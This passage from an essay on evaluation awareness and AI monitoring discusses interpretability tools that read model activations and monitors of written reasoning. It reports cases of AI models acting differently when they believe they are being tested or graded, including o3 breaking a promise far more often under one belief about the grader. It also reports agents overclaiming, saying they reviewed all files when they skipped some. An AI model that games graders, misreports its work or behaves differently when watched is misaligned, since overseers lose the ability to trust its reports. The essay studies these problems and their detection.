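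Other results are more reassuring. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Kaplan's own experiments found as much drift on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others.

Malware that stops early in a sandbox creates the same difficulty. Doping is a weaker comparison. An athlete who expects a test can prepare for it, but drawing the blood does not change it, just as running a detector on a photograph does not change the photograph.

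### Monitors that read a model's internals

Monitors that examine a model's internal activity might detect deception or signs that it has recognized a test, even if the model never puts either into words. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has moved away from trying to explain them completely and toward work that can help safety within about 18 months. This is partly out of concern that monitors limited to outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models do more of their thinking internally.

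*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that turns activations into ordinary text. It consists of two copies of a model trained together. The first describes an activation vector in words, and the second reconstructs the vector from the description. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favors informative descriptions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally treated its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

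The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The tool also starts from copies of the model it describes, so a new model may need a new tool, just as a new image generator often requires a retrained detector.

According to Lindsey, improving, testing and deploying monitors that read activations directly is more urgent because written reasoning may come to reveal less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade.

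Simpler monitors can still be valuable. OpenAI concluded that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, had it been running. Henry notes that the published investigations by OpenAI and METR never mention reading the model's internals.

### Drift without an evader

The strongest objection to the whole comparison is that forgers and dopers intend to avoid detection, while a model may only drift. Bianco's ranking of evidence assumes an attacker who notices a block and chooses the easiest way around it. An agent that skips files but reports a full review may have no such aim, and may only be producing the kind of ending that finished reports usually have. Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined overclaiming without reference to intent.

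Reasoning about graders can also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI found that such reasoning increased during o3's training, in tests of ability and games as well as tests of alignment. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* criticizes how OpenAI's researchers interpreted this finding, but also quotes their statement that the reasoning "does not in itself cause harm".

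The lesson about selection still applies despite the objection, because selection does not require intent. If graders reward reports that sound complete, training will favor such reports whether or not the model is trying to deceive anyone. If the grader also serves as the detector, the model is still adapting to the detector.

Intent matters more for deciding which outputs to check. A summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* contrasts models that systematically pursue unintended goals with models that fail as a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal. Suppose a developer checks a random tenth of an agent's reports and finds false claims in 5% of them. If the errors are aimless, about 5% of the unchecked reports probably contain false claims too. If the agent is deceiving deliberately and can tell which reports the developer will check, the unchecked ones could be much worse.

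The two cases differ in whether behavior depends on what the model expects a grader to reward or detect. The late version of o3 broke its promise in 87% of runs under one belief about the grader and 9% under the other, which aimless drift would not explain. Nobody has published the equivalent experiment for overclaiming, in which agents would do the same file reviews with different beliefs about whether anyone compares their reports with the logs. Telling the agents whether anyone checks might not work, because a capable model could take the announcement for a test. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly for that reason.
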